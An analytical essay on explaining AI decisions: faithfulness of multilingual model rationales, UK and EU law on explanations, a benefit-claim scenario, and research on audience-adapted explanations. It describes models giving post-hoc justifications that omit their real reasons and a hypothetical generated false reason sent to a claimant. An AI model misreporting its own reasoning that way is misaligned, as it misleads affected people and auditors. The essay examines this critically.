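Language differences cause a more practical problem for organisations that receive messages in many languages but review them in English. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who writes in Hindi that a payment has left his account but has not arrived. A model's English summary sometimes mentions only that the transaction failed, so a support worker who reads it may not look for the missing money.

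To study how the language of an explanation affects its faithfulness, the researchers used three collections of test items in English. In one, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in another whether a text supports a claim, and in the last whether a post is hate speech. The experiment worked like this:

1. Translation software turned the items into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali.
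2. A model read each item, chose a label, copied one to three pieces of evidence from the item word for word, and wrote a short explanation.
3. The researchers ran the translated items twice, once asking for the explanation in the language of the item and once in English.

The evidence stayed in the original language both times, so the researchers could compare it directly. The language requested for the explanation can affect the evidence, even though the model copies that out first, because the model receives the language instruction before it writes anything. Asking for the explanation before the evidence made no significant difference.

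### Measuring the evidence

Let M be the words that the model cites as evidence, and H the words that match a human explanation. Span agreement measures how far they overlap:

span agreement = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

Here |M| is the number of words in M, and M ∩ H contains the words in both M and H. Banerjee and colleagues use this as a rough measure of plausibility. They checked it by asking bilingual people to rate how convincing they found a sample of the explanations, and the ratings correlated with span agreement at 0.67.

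Two other measures concern faithfulness. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to input x, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For N inputs:

comprehensiveness = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ with the cited words masked)]

sufficiency = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ with everything except the cited words masked)]

Comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which the label changes when software hides the evidence. Sufficiency is the share in which the evidence alone produces the same label.

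Suppose a bank's software labels a message urgent if it contains "stolen" or "block", and routine otherwise. A customer writes "card stolen please block", and a clerk thinks "stolen" is the important word.

| Words cited as evidence | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stolen" | 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1 | 0, because "block" keeps the message urgent | 1 |
| "stolen", "block" | 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 | 1, because the message becomes routine | 1 |

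Citing only "stolen" agrees perfectly with the clerk, but it gives the false impression that the message would have been routine without that word.

### What changed when the model explained itself in English

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each cell, the first number is for an explanation in the item's language and the second is for an explanation in English.

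| Language of the item | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Arabic | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 | 0.500 → 0.538 |
| Bengali | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.375 → 0.507 |
| Chinese | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.597 → 0.516 |

For the Hindi items, hiding the evidence changed the label in about 72% of cases when the model explained itself in Hindi, but in only 46% when it did so in English. The evidence given with the English explanations therefore mattered less to the model's answer, even though the share of correct labels barely changed, from 81.1% to 80.6%. Rewording the prompt in five ways shifted comprehensiveness by only about 0.03, far less than the gap between the two languages.

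The researchers made 24 such comparisons, covering three tasks, four languages and two models (Qwen and Llama3.1-8B). Comprehensiveness fell in all 24, and 19 of the falls were statistically significant. Sufficiency rose in all 24, but span agreement rose in only 16. For Chinese, span agreement fell with Qwen in the table above and with both models on checking claims. For Hindi, it fell with Llama on the sentence task, from 0.545 to 0.509. On hate speech, it fell in half of the comparisons. The trade-off in the paper's subtitle, more plausible but less faithful, therefore describes many of the results but not all.

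In one of the paper's examples, a Hindi text states that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The model has to decide whether this supports the statement that she used an umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation cited both the rain and the taking of the umbrella, and hiding both changed the label, whereas its English explanation cited only the rain, and hiding that did not change the label. Span agreement fell from 0.67 to 0.50, so the example illustrates only the loss of comprehensiveness, although Banerjee and colleagues present it as a case of high span agreement.

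Shorter evidence could also lower comprehensiveness by itself, because hiding one phrase removes less information than hiding two. But it should normally lower sufficiency too, and sufficiency rose every time.

Banerjee and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign that the model is justifying its answer after the fact with evidence it did not need. The bank example allows a milder interpretation. "Stolen" is enough to make the message urgent, and its comprehensiveness is zero only because "block" is enough too. A model's English explanation may similarly give one real reason out of several. Deletion tests can't easily distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason they would miss the effect of a claimant being asleep if her claim was also late. Either way, the explanation leaves out something the reader needs to predict what would change the answer.

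The language mismatch may also not be the whole cause. When Qwen checked English claims and explained its answers in English, it scored only 0.271 for comprehensiveness, close to its 0.240 for Arabic claims with English explanations. With Arabic explanations, it scored 0.634. On this task, English explanations seem to come with less necessary evidence even when the claim is in English.

In the hate speech items, an explanation in English can miss the words that determined the label. The writer of one Chinese post uses a slur, calls the targeted group trash and wants it out of the city. When Llama explained its label in Chinese, it cited the slur and the word "trash", and hiding those words changed the label from hate speech to merely offensive. When it explained itself in English, it cited the general hostility but not the slur, and hiding that evidence did not change the label. For a claim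 about Rabindranath Tagore winning the Nobel Prize in 1913, the model found the decisive words in both conditions, probably because names and dates depend little on the surrounding language.

Both models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different in the much larger models that companies use now. The texts were machine translations of English originals. Bilingual reviewers checked 50 items in each language, but even a correct translation may not read like a real complaint, with its slang, spelling mistakes and mixture of Hindi and English. For the sentence task, the researchers identified the words people considered important by matching people's written explanations to the text. This missed many matches, especially in Arabic, where word forms change a lot, so span agreement is the least reliable of the measures.

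### An auditor who reads only English

Suppose an auditor at the bank's head office reads only English and wants to know whether the software sorts Hindi complaints for good reasons. The English explanations can help her see roughly what customers are writing about, but they are weak evidence of why the model chose a label. If the Qwen result for Hindi held at her bank, more than half of the explanations would cite words the model didn't need to choose the label. The accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this problem, because they would be almost the same whichever language the model used for its explanations.

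A content moderator with the same limitation might wrongly infer from the English explanation of the Chinese post that the model had not detected the slur, or that it would classify a post containing the slur but no other hostility as harmless. The Chinese explanation points to the slur directly.

Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking explanations in the language of the input, reporting comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside any measure of overlap, and treating English explanations as summaries. The auditor could do part of this without knowing Hindi, by using software to hide the cited words, run the model again and count how often the label changes. But she would need a Hindi reader to judge whether the cited words are a good reason for the label, at least for a sample of complaints.

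She could also have the model explain itself in Hindi and then have the explanation translated separately. That way, the model would not be asked for English when it selects the evidence, although Banerjee and colleagues did not test this approach. The translation could still introduce errors.

Translating the complaint into English and asking the model about the translation would be a worse shortcut, because the model may respond differently to it. In Jeripity Venkata's comparison of personal advice from AI models, Claude's advice became more collectivist when the prompt was in the user's native language, while Gemini's became more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice changed only in response to the country the user mentioned.

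The customer is better placed than the auditor to notice some of these mistakes. If the bank told him in Hindi that it was treating his complaint as a failed transaction, he could reply that the money had already left his account.

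## People affected by a decision: official guidance and the law

Official guidance and the law determine when an organisation such as the bank has to tell people how it handled their case. The Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020. It advises organisations on how to explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected.

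### Six types of explanation

The guidance separates outcome-based explanations, which give the reasons for a particular result, from process-based explanations, which show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. One part of the guidance, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, lists six types of explanation and describes what each can cover in its process-based and outcome-based forms.

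| Type | About the particular decision | About the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale | Why the decision came out as it did | How the organisation made sure it could explain the system's results |
| Responsibility | Whom to ask for a human review, and how the review works | Who built the system, who runs it and who answers for it |
| Data | What information went into the decision, and where it came from | How the organisation chose and checked its training and test data |
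| Fairness | Whether similar people got the same result | What the organisation did to find and reduce bias |
| Safety and performance | Whether the system worked reliably this time, and how uncertain the result is | How accurate, secure and robust the system was in tests |
| Impact | What the decision means for the person, and what might have changed it | Which effects on people and society the organisation considered |

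When a person makes the decision with help from AI, the ICO also expects the organisation to explain how and why that person reached it.

Not everyone needs all six types of explanation. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors that affect which types should come first, based mainly on research with members of the public. The ICO considers the first factor, domain, perhaps the most important. People want to know about safety where lives are at risk, and about fairness where discrimination is a common worry. Even advertising can raise questions of fairness, as when a system shows advertisements for leadership jobs mainly to men. The second factor is the decision's impact on the person, which can range from being sent to a particular airport ticket counter to losing their liberty.

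The third factor is the kind of data. A customer refused a loan because of her spending can use the reasons to change how she spends, but a patient, who can't change his genes, may care more about what a diagnosis means and how reliable it is. The fourth is urgency, because people with little time mostly need to know what happens next and whether the system is safe. The last is the audience, including how much people know and whether they need adjustments for a disability.

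The ICO suggests that people without relevant expertise may sometimes prefer to leave the reasoning to an expert, such as a doctor. This makes more sense for a genetic diagnosis than for a refused benefit claim, because claimants often know the facts of their case better than anyone else.

This guidance has limited legal force because, as the ICO's *Part 2* states, it is good practice and not a statutory code. The regulator put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The law firm Edwin Coe notes in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* that the regulator has a legal duty to produce a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.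 In November 2026, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its new guidance on these subjects as forthcoming.

Much of the 2020 guidance is written for systems that turn a list of variables into a score. Under it, organisations should identify which variables most influenced a result, which is much harder when the result is a page of generated text. The division into process and outcome explanations still works for generative systems because it doesn't depend on how the model calculates its output.

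### What happens after the model's output

The Alan Turing Institute uses the same division in its account of situated explanations and distinguishes three kinds of outcome. The model outcome is what the model produces. The system outcome is what the surrounding software does with that output, such as displaying a recommendation. The societal outcome is what then happens in the world.

In the Institute's example, a model labels surveillance images by whether they show illegal deforestation. Two national bodies receive such a label, and one asks the local authorities to investigate while the other does nothing. An account of the model's internal processes and training data might explain the label but not why the second body did nothing.

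That body may have a policy of ignoring predictions below a certain confidence score unless it has more assurance about how the model calculates the score. It might then ask which experts helped to choose the threshold, why the developers chose their performance measures, and whether they had prepared the system for low-resolution images. The Institute recommends checking whether work done at each stage of the project, from design to deployment, could help to answer these questions.

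This encourages people to look for causes outside the model, but a list of project stages does not by itself explain a decision. "The score was 70%, and our policy requires 90%" would explain why the body did nothing. An environmental group that wanted to change the policy would also need to know who chose 90%.

The Institute also advises teams to put more effort into explainability the greater a system's impact and scope. A system that uses mass surveillance to decide who can use public services needs a great deal of explainability, while one that generates lift jingles needs almost none. The Institute accepts that budgets and expertise are limited, but warns teams against working out the bare minimum and stopping there.

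The rule is sensible for planning, though impact can be high when scope is low, or the reverse. A tool that one small council uses for forty carers has little scope, yet a wrong refusal could cost a carer a large part of their income.

An early use of the term "situated explanation" comes from research on online games. In *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, Kou and Gui (2020) studied League of Legends players whom an AI-led moderation system had punished for toxic behaviour. The penalties ranged from chat bans to permanent suspension, and players discussed them on a forum hosted by the game's developer. They wanted to know what separated acceptable from toxic behaviour, how the system had reached its decision, and what they could do next.

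Kou and Gui treat explanation as something a community does together. Players who can't see inside the system may well guess wrongly about how it works, but they can compare cases. For example, if twenty players were banned after using the same harmless phrase, they could discover a fault that none of them could infer from a single ban.

### A carer's claim

Suppose a man claims a weekly benefit for people who look after a relative. The rules require at least 30 hours of care a week. His form lists 20 hours from Monday to Friday in a table on page 3 and 14 hours at weekends in a table on page 6. The total is 34, so he qualifies.

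A language model summarises the form for an official: "The claimant cares for his mother for 20 hours on weekdays." The summary leaves out the hours he cares for her at weekends. The official, who has 40 claims to decide that day, takes 20 hours as the total and refuses the claim.

The model outcome here is the summary. The system outcome is a screen that shows the summary first and keeps the form behind a link. The societal outcome is that the man loses money he is entitled to, and may have to take on paid work and spend less time caring for his mother.

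By the ICO's factors, he should first hear the reason, the data behind it, and how to get a review. The decision affects his income, he can dispute the facts it relies on, and his rent may be due. When the office writes to him, nobody there knows that the summary is incomplete, so the letter has to give him a chance to notice:

> We have refused your claim because we counted 20 hours of care a week and the rules require at least 30. We took this number from a summary of your form that a computer program wrote. We enclose the summary, which may have left something out. If you provide more than 20 hours of care, you have until 14 March to phone or write to us. You do not need to send new evidence. An official who did not make this decision will read your whole form and reply within two weeks.

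He can see that the weekends are missing without knowing anything about language models. He would have been much less likely to notice this if the letter had falsely said that the office had carefully considered all his evidence.

The official needs her explanation before she decides, beside the summary:

> A language model wrote this summary of a nine-page form. In a test on 500 past claims, it left out an important fact in 15, mostly when the form had more than one table. A word search found care hours mentioned on pages 3 and 6. Before you refuse a claim because of hours, add up the hours on the form yourself.

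The word search doesn't depend on the model, and it takes her straight to the page that the summary missed.

An auditor has to judge the whole arrangement, so the office should give him its records:

> We have used the same model and prompt since 1 January. For every claim, we keep the form, the summary, the decision and a record of whether the official opened the form. Officials have refused 2,000 claims after reading a summary, 1,200 of them without opening the form. Of the 300 people who asked for a review, 90 succeeded, 40 of them because the summary had left something out. We tested the system on 500 past claims, all in English, including 60 handwritten forms. The head of claims approved the system and is responsible for it.

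These figures should worry him. The model left out an important fact in 3% of the test claims, but reviewers found such an omission in at least 13% of the cases they looked at. Some difference is likely, because an omission can itself cause a refusal and people with good cases are more likely to ask for a review. He should still read a random sample of the other 1,700 refused claims, with help from someone who knows the language if a form isn't in English.

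He should also ask what the office means by accuracy. The ICO gives the example of "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives", which is a slip, since higher precision means fewer false positives among the results. For summaries, the two relevant measures are:

precision = correct facts in the summary / all facts in the summary

recall = relevant facts in the summary / all relevant facts in the form

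If the relevant facts are the weekday and weekend hours, the carer's summary has a precision of 100% (1/1) and a recall of 50% (1/2). An office that measured only precision would count it as perfect.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

In the EU, the carer's legal position depends first on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

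A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. In 2019, an Austrian court held that this explanation was not enough. The agency sent nothing more, but the city enforcement authority decided that the agency had met its obligation. CK went to court again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

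An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended that CK receive the data used, the mathematical formula, and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, and the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

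It based this on the purpose of the right. People can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

According to the Court, if the real assessment differed from the one CK had received, she could demand the real one, and the agency would have to explain how it had reached that result. An organisation that believes the explanation contains trade secrets must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

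The ruling requires an explanation to be true, but it doesn't give the recipient a reliable way to check. CK had reason to be suspicious because a very good score didn't fit with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a false explanation that matched the refusal, she might never have questioned it. The GDPR gives regulators access to the data and information they need to investigate, but somebody usually has to suspect a problem first.

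### When a person makes the final decision

Article 15(1)(h) may not help the carer, because a human official refused his claim. In the earlier SCHUFA case, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*. The carer could argue that the official drew strongly on the summary, particularly as she never opened the form. But SCHUFA concerned a prediction about a person that one company sold to another, and a court might treat an office's summary of a form differently.

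It would be simpler for him to use the ordinary right of access, which applies whether or not a decision was automated. The judgment confirms that people can use this right to obtain assessments that an organisation has generated about them. The summary contains personal data about him, so he can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. The summary would be more useful to him than any account of the model's logic.

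In the UK, new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the general ban on significant automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, a decision is automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. An official who only reads a summary may not be meaningfully involved. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* (2026), the ICO found that recruitment tools described as decision support were often making the decisions. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

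### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers decisions like the carer's more directly. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output.

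The right under Article 86 applies only if the system is one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

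Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, provided that they pose no significant risk of harm and don't profile people. An office could cite this exemption to argue that its summarising tool falls outside the rules because it only prepares files. That argument would be weak here, because the official took the decisive number from the summary.

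The right's start date is also complicated. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. An amending regulation, which EUR-Lex lists as published on 24 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but neither changed Article 86 nor postponed it by name. Formally, therefore, the right has applied since 2 August.

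In practice, the carer probably can't use it yet. Under the amending text reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems already in use before that date, the Act will apply to the organisations using them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

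The most natural reading is that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027, and that the carer may have to wait until August 2030 if the office keeps its present system unchanged, because that system was in use before then. A court could decide otherwise, since the legislators left Article 86 itself out of the postponement.

### Could a generated reason satisfy the law?

Suppose the carer asks why the summary left out his weekend hours. The office enters his question, and the model generates this reply: "I focused on weekday hours because the scheme assesses regular care." The rules contain no such distinction, but the reply is short and easy to understand, and an official might well send it to him.

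If Article 15(1)(h) applies, this answer should fail. The Court requires an account of what the organisation actually applied, and a false reason does not provide one, however clear it is. The false reason would also hurt the carer's case, because he would argue that weekend care is regular care when he only needs to point to page 6.

The reason a model gives might be true, but self-explanations leave out the real cause so often that the office would have no good grounds for believing it without further evidence. The case concerned a credit score and the Court didn't discuss language models, so it's unclear how the Court would treat an honest but unverified reason.

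The office could find out more by experiment. Suppose it runs the original form through the model 50 times, and the summary leaves out the weekend hours 18 times. It then combines the two tables into one and runs the form another 50 times, and the hours are missing only once, a drop from 36% to 2%. The office can now truthfully write, "When a form lists hours in two tables, our program sometimes leaves one of them out." This accurately describes how the system behaves, though it doesn't explain what happened inside the model or why 32 of the first 50 summaries were complete.

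That may or may not count as "principles actually applied", depending on how strictly one reads the phrase. On a strict reading, it refers to the model's internal computation. Nobody can fully describe that computation for a large language model, so under this reading organisations couldn't lawfully let one make significant decisions on its own. On a looser reading, the phrase covers the input data, the instructions, the decision rule, and how the result changes when the data change.

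The Court was willing to accept information about how different data would have changed the result. This supports the looser reading, since such information describes the system's behaviour and not its mechanism. But the Court also refused to accept complexity as an excuse, so the safest course for an office that can't explain its system well enough is to change the system. For example, the model could copy out the hours from each table for an official to correct, and ordinary software could add them up and compare the total with 30.

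Article 86 requires less information about the model. Without knowing the model's internals, the office could truthfully answer that a language model wrote the summary, that the official relied on it, and that the main element of the decision was a total of 20 hours. The danger is that organisations will send everyone the same sentence, such as "AI assisted our staff in reviewing your claim", which would be true but give the carer nothing to dispute.

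### Can an account of the process replace a reason?

An office that can't explain a model's output may instead describe how carefully it tested the model. It could tell the carer that the test covered 500 past claims, that the model left out something important in 3% of them, and that the officials had training. This might help him decide whether to ask for a review. But people whose summaries were complete would get the same information, so it wouldn't explain why his own claim failed.

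The office can explain the refusal without knowing why the model dropped a table. The official refused the claim because she counted 20 hours and the rules require 30, and the model's opacity is no reason to withhold that. The ICO similarly treats responsible processes and clear reasons for the outcome as two separate parts of justifying a decision, and the first doesn't replace the second.

Facts about the process belong in the explanation when they helped cause the result. With 40 claims in a seven-hour day, the official had about ten minutes for each, which may be why she didn't open the form. "The official read only the summary" describes both how the office works and what went wrong with this claim. The confidence threshold in the deforestation example is likewise both part of the process and a cause of the result.

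The gap is more serious if the model gives only a rating, such as "care need: low". The carer then has no statement to compare with his form, and the official has nothing to check. Good test results would show that such ratings are usually right, but not whether his is an exception. The office could rerun the model with parts of the form changed, which might show what the rating depends on. If that doesn't produce a clear answer, an official who hasn't seen the rating should decide the claim again from the form and give her own reasons. Otherwise the rating may influence her decision without appearing in her reasons.

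## Having a language model adapt explanations to an audience

The benefits office in the carer's case needed three explanations of one refusal, for the claimant, the official and the auditor. An office handling thousands of claims from people who read a dozen languages could not write every version by hand, but a language model could draft them in seconds. The drafts would have to be true as well as suited to their readers, but early research on adapting explanations mostly measured whether they suited their readers.

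### Telling the model who is reading

*Situated Natural Language Explanations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed describing the reader in the prompt. Its example is an online shop that recommends a helmet to somebody who searched for "bike". A shopper in a hurry only needs to read that helmets make cycling safer, while a careful one may want to know what California law requires of riders under 18.

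They compared prompts for a "busy" reader with prompts for a reader who wants detail, and varied the wording in three ways:

- The prompt either described the reader ("a busy audience") or asked for a feature of the text ("in short").
- It either cast the model as a helpful assistant or didn't.
- It either broke off at "because", for the model to continue, or was a complete sentence.

The models had to explain the answers to 1,000 common-sense questions. One question describes ten apples on a tree, three of which fall off, and asks what this is an example of. The answer is "a maths problem". ChatGPT explained to the busy reader that the problem involves counting apples, and to the other reader that it involves subtracting 3 from 10.

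ChatGPT and Cohere Command, the two larger models in the main comparison, wrote longer explanations for the reader who wanted detail, while the smaller models barely adapted. Using complete sentences tended to produce longer and more convincing text, but the effects of the other two techniques depended on the model and the reader.

"Convincing" here means convincing to another language model, which filled in a blank after the question "Is this choice convincing?" Let y₀ be the weight it gave to "yes" over "no" without an explanation, and y₁ the weight with one:

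convincingness = ½ × (y₁ − y₀ + 1)

A score of 0.5 means the explanation made no difference. A false explanation can score as well as a true one. Zhu and colleagues write that a good explanation should be both faithful and suitable, but none of their eight measures tests faithfulness.

### Three audiences for each fact

*Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations* (Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) introduces a test set for measuring this adaptation directly. It pairs each of 100 statements with three audiences, and the researchers wrote a reference explanation for every pair. For the statement "Educational technology can be meaningful", the audiences are students, teachers and parents. The explanation for students mentions enjoyable, personalised learning, the one for teachers mentions automating tasks, and the one for parents mentions resources for helping their children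 study.

Each audience also has a "desired feature", which describes what it is interested in. The main templates combine these pieces:

| What the prompt names | Template |
| --- | --- |
| Only the statement | `{explanandum} because` |
| The audience | `Following is an explanation towards {audience}. {explanandum} because` |
| The desired feature | `Following is an explanation about {desired feature}. {explanandum} because` |
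| Both | `Following is an explanation towards {audience}, about {desired feature}. {explanandum} because` |
| The audience, with a persona | `You are a helpful assistant explaining to {audience}. {explanandum} because` |

For parents, the fourth template becomes "Following is an explanation towards parents, about engaging resources for helping their children study. Educational technology can be meaningful because". The researchers also tried asking a model to write its own prompt and giving it the reference explanations for the other two audiences as examples.

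### Working out the score

To score a generated explanation, software turns it and the three references into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then compares the explanation with each reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Let s₁ be the similarity to the reference for the intended audience, and s₂ and s₃ the similarities to the other two. The software turns these into a probability for the intended audience and takes the negative logarithm:

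p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

matching score = −ln p

Lower scores are better. An explanation that resembles all three references equally gets p = 1/3 and a score of ln 3 (about 1.099), which is chance level.

Suppose an explanation written for parents has a similarity of 0.63 to the parents' reference and 0.51 to each of the other two. The exponentials are 1.878, 1.665 and 1.665, so p = 1.878 / 5.208 = 0.361, and the score is 1.020.

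That is almost exactly the best result from these techniques. Templates that named both the audience and the desired feature averaged 1.021 across seven models, compared with 1.046 for the audience alone and 1.040 for the feature alone. If the two wrong audiences score alike, the gap in similarity is

s₁ − s₂ = ln(2p / (1 − p))

With p = exp(−1.021) = 0.360, the gap is about 0.12. For templates that named only the audience it is about 0.08.

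High scores are hard to reach with this formula because references about the same statement resemble each other. If their similarity were 0.6, a word-for-word copy of the right reference would score only about 0.85. On that assumption, the best templates achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over chance. The average also doesn't show how often the right audience came first, because a small lead on every statement could produce the same average as a large lead on a few.

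Some of that improvement may come from the prompt containing part of the answer. The desired feature for parents is an interest in resources for helping their children study, and the reference includes the point that educational technology provides such resources. A model that repeats the prompt will therefore move closer to the reference. A real parent who asks a chatbot about educational technology may not mention this interest.

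Length affects the score too. The references average about 30 words, while GPT-4's explanations averaged 422 and scored worse than GPT-3.5's, which averaged 138. Qiu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's worse score to its long lists of overly specific points. A busy parent might agree, but a teacher choosing software might prefer the list, and the researchers asked neither. Including the persona made little difference (1.034 with it, 1.038 without). According to the paper's abstract, prompts written by models lead to better-fitted explanations, but in the results these prompts do worse than the template that names both.

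The models in these two papers all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models adapt. Some newer results are still unimpressive. *ELI-Why* (2025) asked models for explanations at elementary, high-school and graduate level. The texts for higher levels were longer and used more complex words, but their reading levels often overlapped. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote for a series of increasingly expert readers. On one measure of the information in the texts, it scored 32%, and 51% when the researchers spread the audiences more widely, from a child to an expert. Even the higher score was close to chance. In one pair of texts, the version for the more expert reader used the simpler phrase, "platform selection".

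The statements that Qiu and colleagues used are also all about the world. A parent can look for evidence that educational technology helps children, regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote the explanation. The test set contains no question about a program's own behavior, such as "Why did the program leave out my weekend hours?" An answer to that question can be well adapted to the reader and still be false in a way the reader can't detect.

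### Explanatory AI

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, treat fitting the reader as the main purpose of an explanation. They propose "Explanatory AI", which would answer "Why does this make sense?", to complement explainable AI, which answers "How did the algorithm decide?" They interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts.

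The nursing staff wanted systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual". During busy shifts they wanted only the bottom line, and on quiet evenings they had patience for more. Some avoided writing in patients' records because they feared making mistakes in German. From the interviews and earlier theory, the researchers derived five requirements, each with two design principles:

| Requirement | Design principles |
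| --- | --- |
| Help people make sense of a recommendation | Offer one mode for acting now and another for learning; reason in the terms of the profession |
| Explain through conversation | Tell a connected story; let people ask follow-up questions |
| Be plausible in context | Ground the reasons in professional knowledge; check more strictly as the stakes rise |
| Adapt to the person | Adjust wording, depth and language; offer text, speech and pictures |
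| Limit mental effort | Show the essentials first; filter out what doesn't bear on the decision |

They illustrate the principles with designs for phone apps, which they did not test with users. One design explains that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding and shows the patient's latest clotting result beside the warning.

Building a system to answer "Why does this make sense?" is risky, because answering it means assuming that the recommendation does make sense. If the recommended dose is wrong, a model that has to justify it will produce a persuasive but unhelpful explanation, like the one-sided ones in the exam experiment. Some of the staff wanted help justifying what they had written in the records, which carries the same risk.

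Meske and colleagues try to prevent this by separating plausibility from factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge, usefulness for the decision, and fidelity to the evidence that an explanation claims to represent. A plausible explanation can lack any of these. They allow an explanation to omit a secondary factor as long as the rest remains true, but never to give a reason that the evidence doesn't support. If nobody can verify an explanation, the system should withhold it or pass the case to a person.

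This rule is sensible, but omission alone can mislead, as the insurer's silence about the missing policy did. Meske and colleagues partly address this by having professionals and the organisation decide which factors an explanation must always include. They acknowledge that simplifying for novices may remove an important qualification, and that novices are the least likely to notice.

### Feeling that one understands

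*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested AI-generated explanations of seven technical charts with 128 people. The charts explained an AI model's predictions or general behaviour, on subjects such as credit risk, bicycle rentals and faulty circuit boards. Participants saw each chart once by itself and once beside an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they understood the model and trusted its prediction.

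| | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and most for the circuit board. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often. Only 75 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar.

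This is good evidence that people like having the text, but nobody tested what they understood. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding explanation may create an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension and error-detection tests for high-stakes uses. They had also run the experiment in 2025 with 63 other people, using explanations from the much older GPT-4o. Perceived understanding rose by 0.43 and trust by 0.30, at least as much as with the newer model. If the ratings mainly reflected the quality of the explanations, we might expect the newer model to have produced larger increases, although the two groups of people may have differed.

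The prompt also makes the increase in trust hard to interpret. It required the model to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any accuracy improvements from the original studies. The text about the circuit board therefore included the finding that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That figure could make anyone more trusting without helping them read the chart. The prompt also named non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers together, so everyone got the same text. The experiment therefore tested whether adding words helps, but not whether adapting them to the reader would help more.

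Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did test performance, but with language models as the readers. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its SHAP scores into prose. The same two models then judged, for example, how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the numbers alone and 39.2% with the prose added, no real difference. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. When the forecasting program received unusual data, the prose made the readers less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable.

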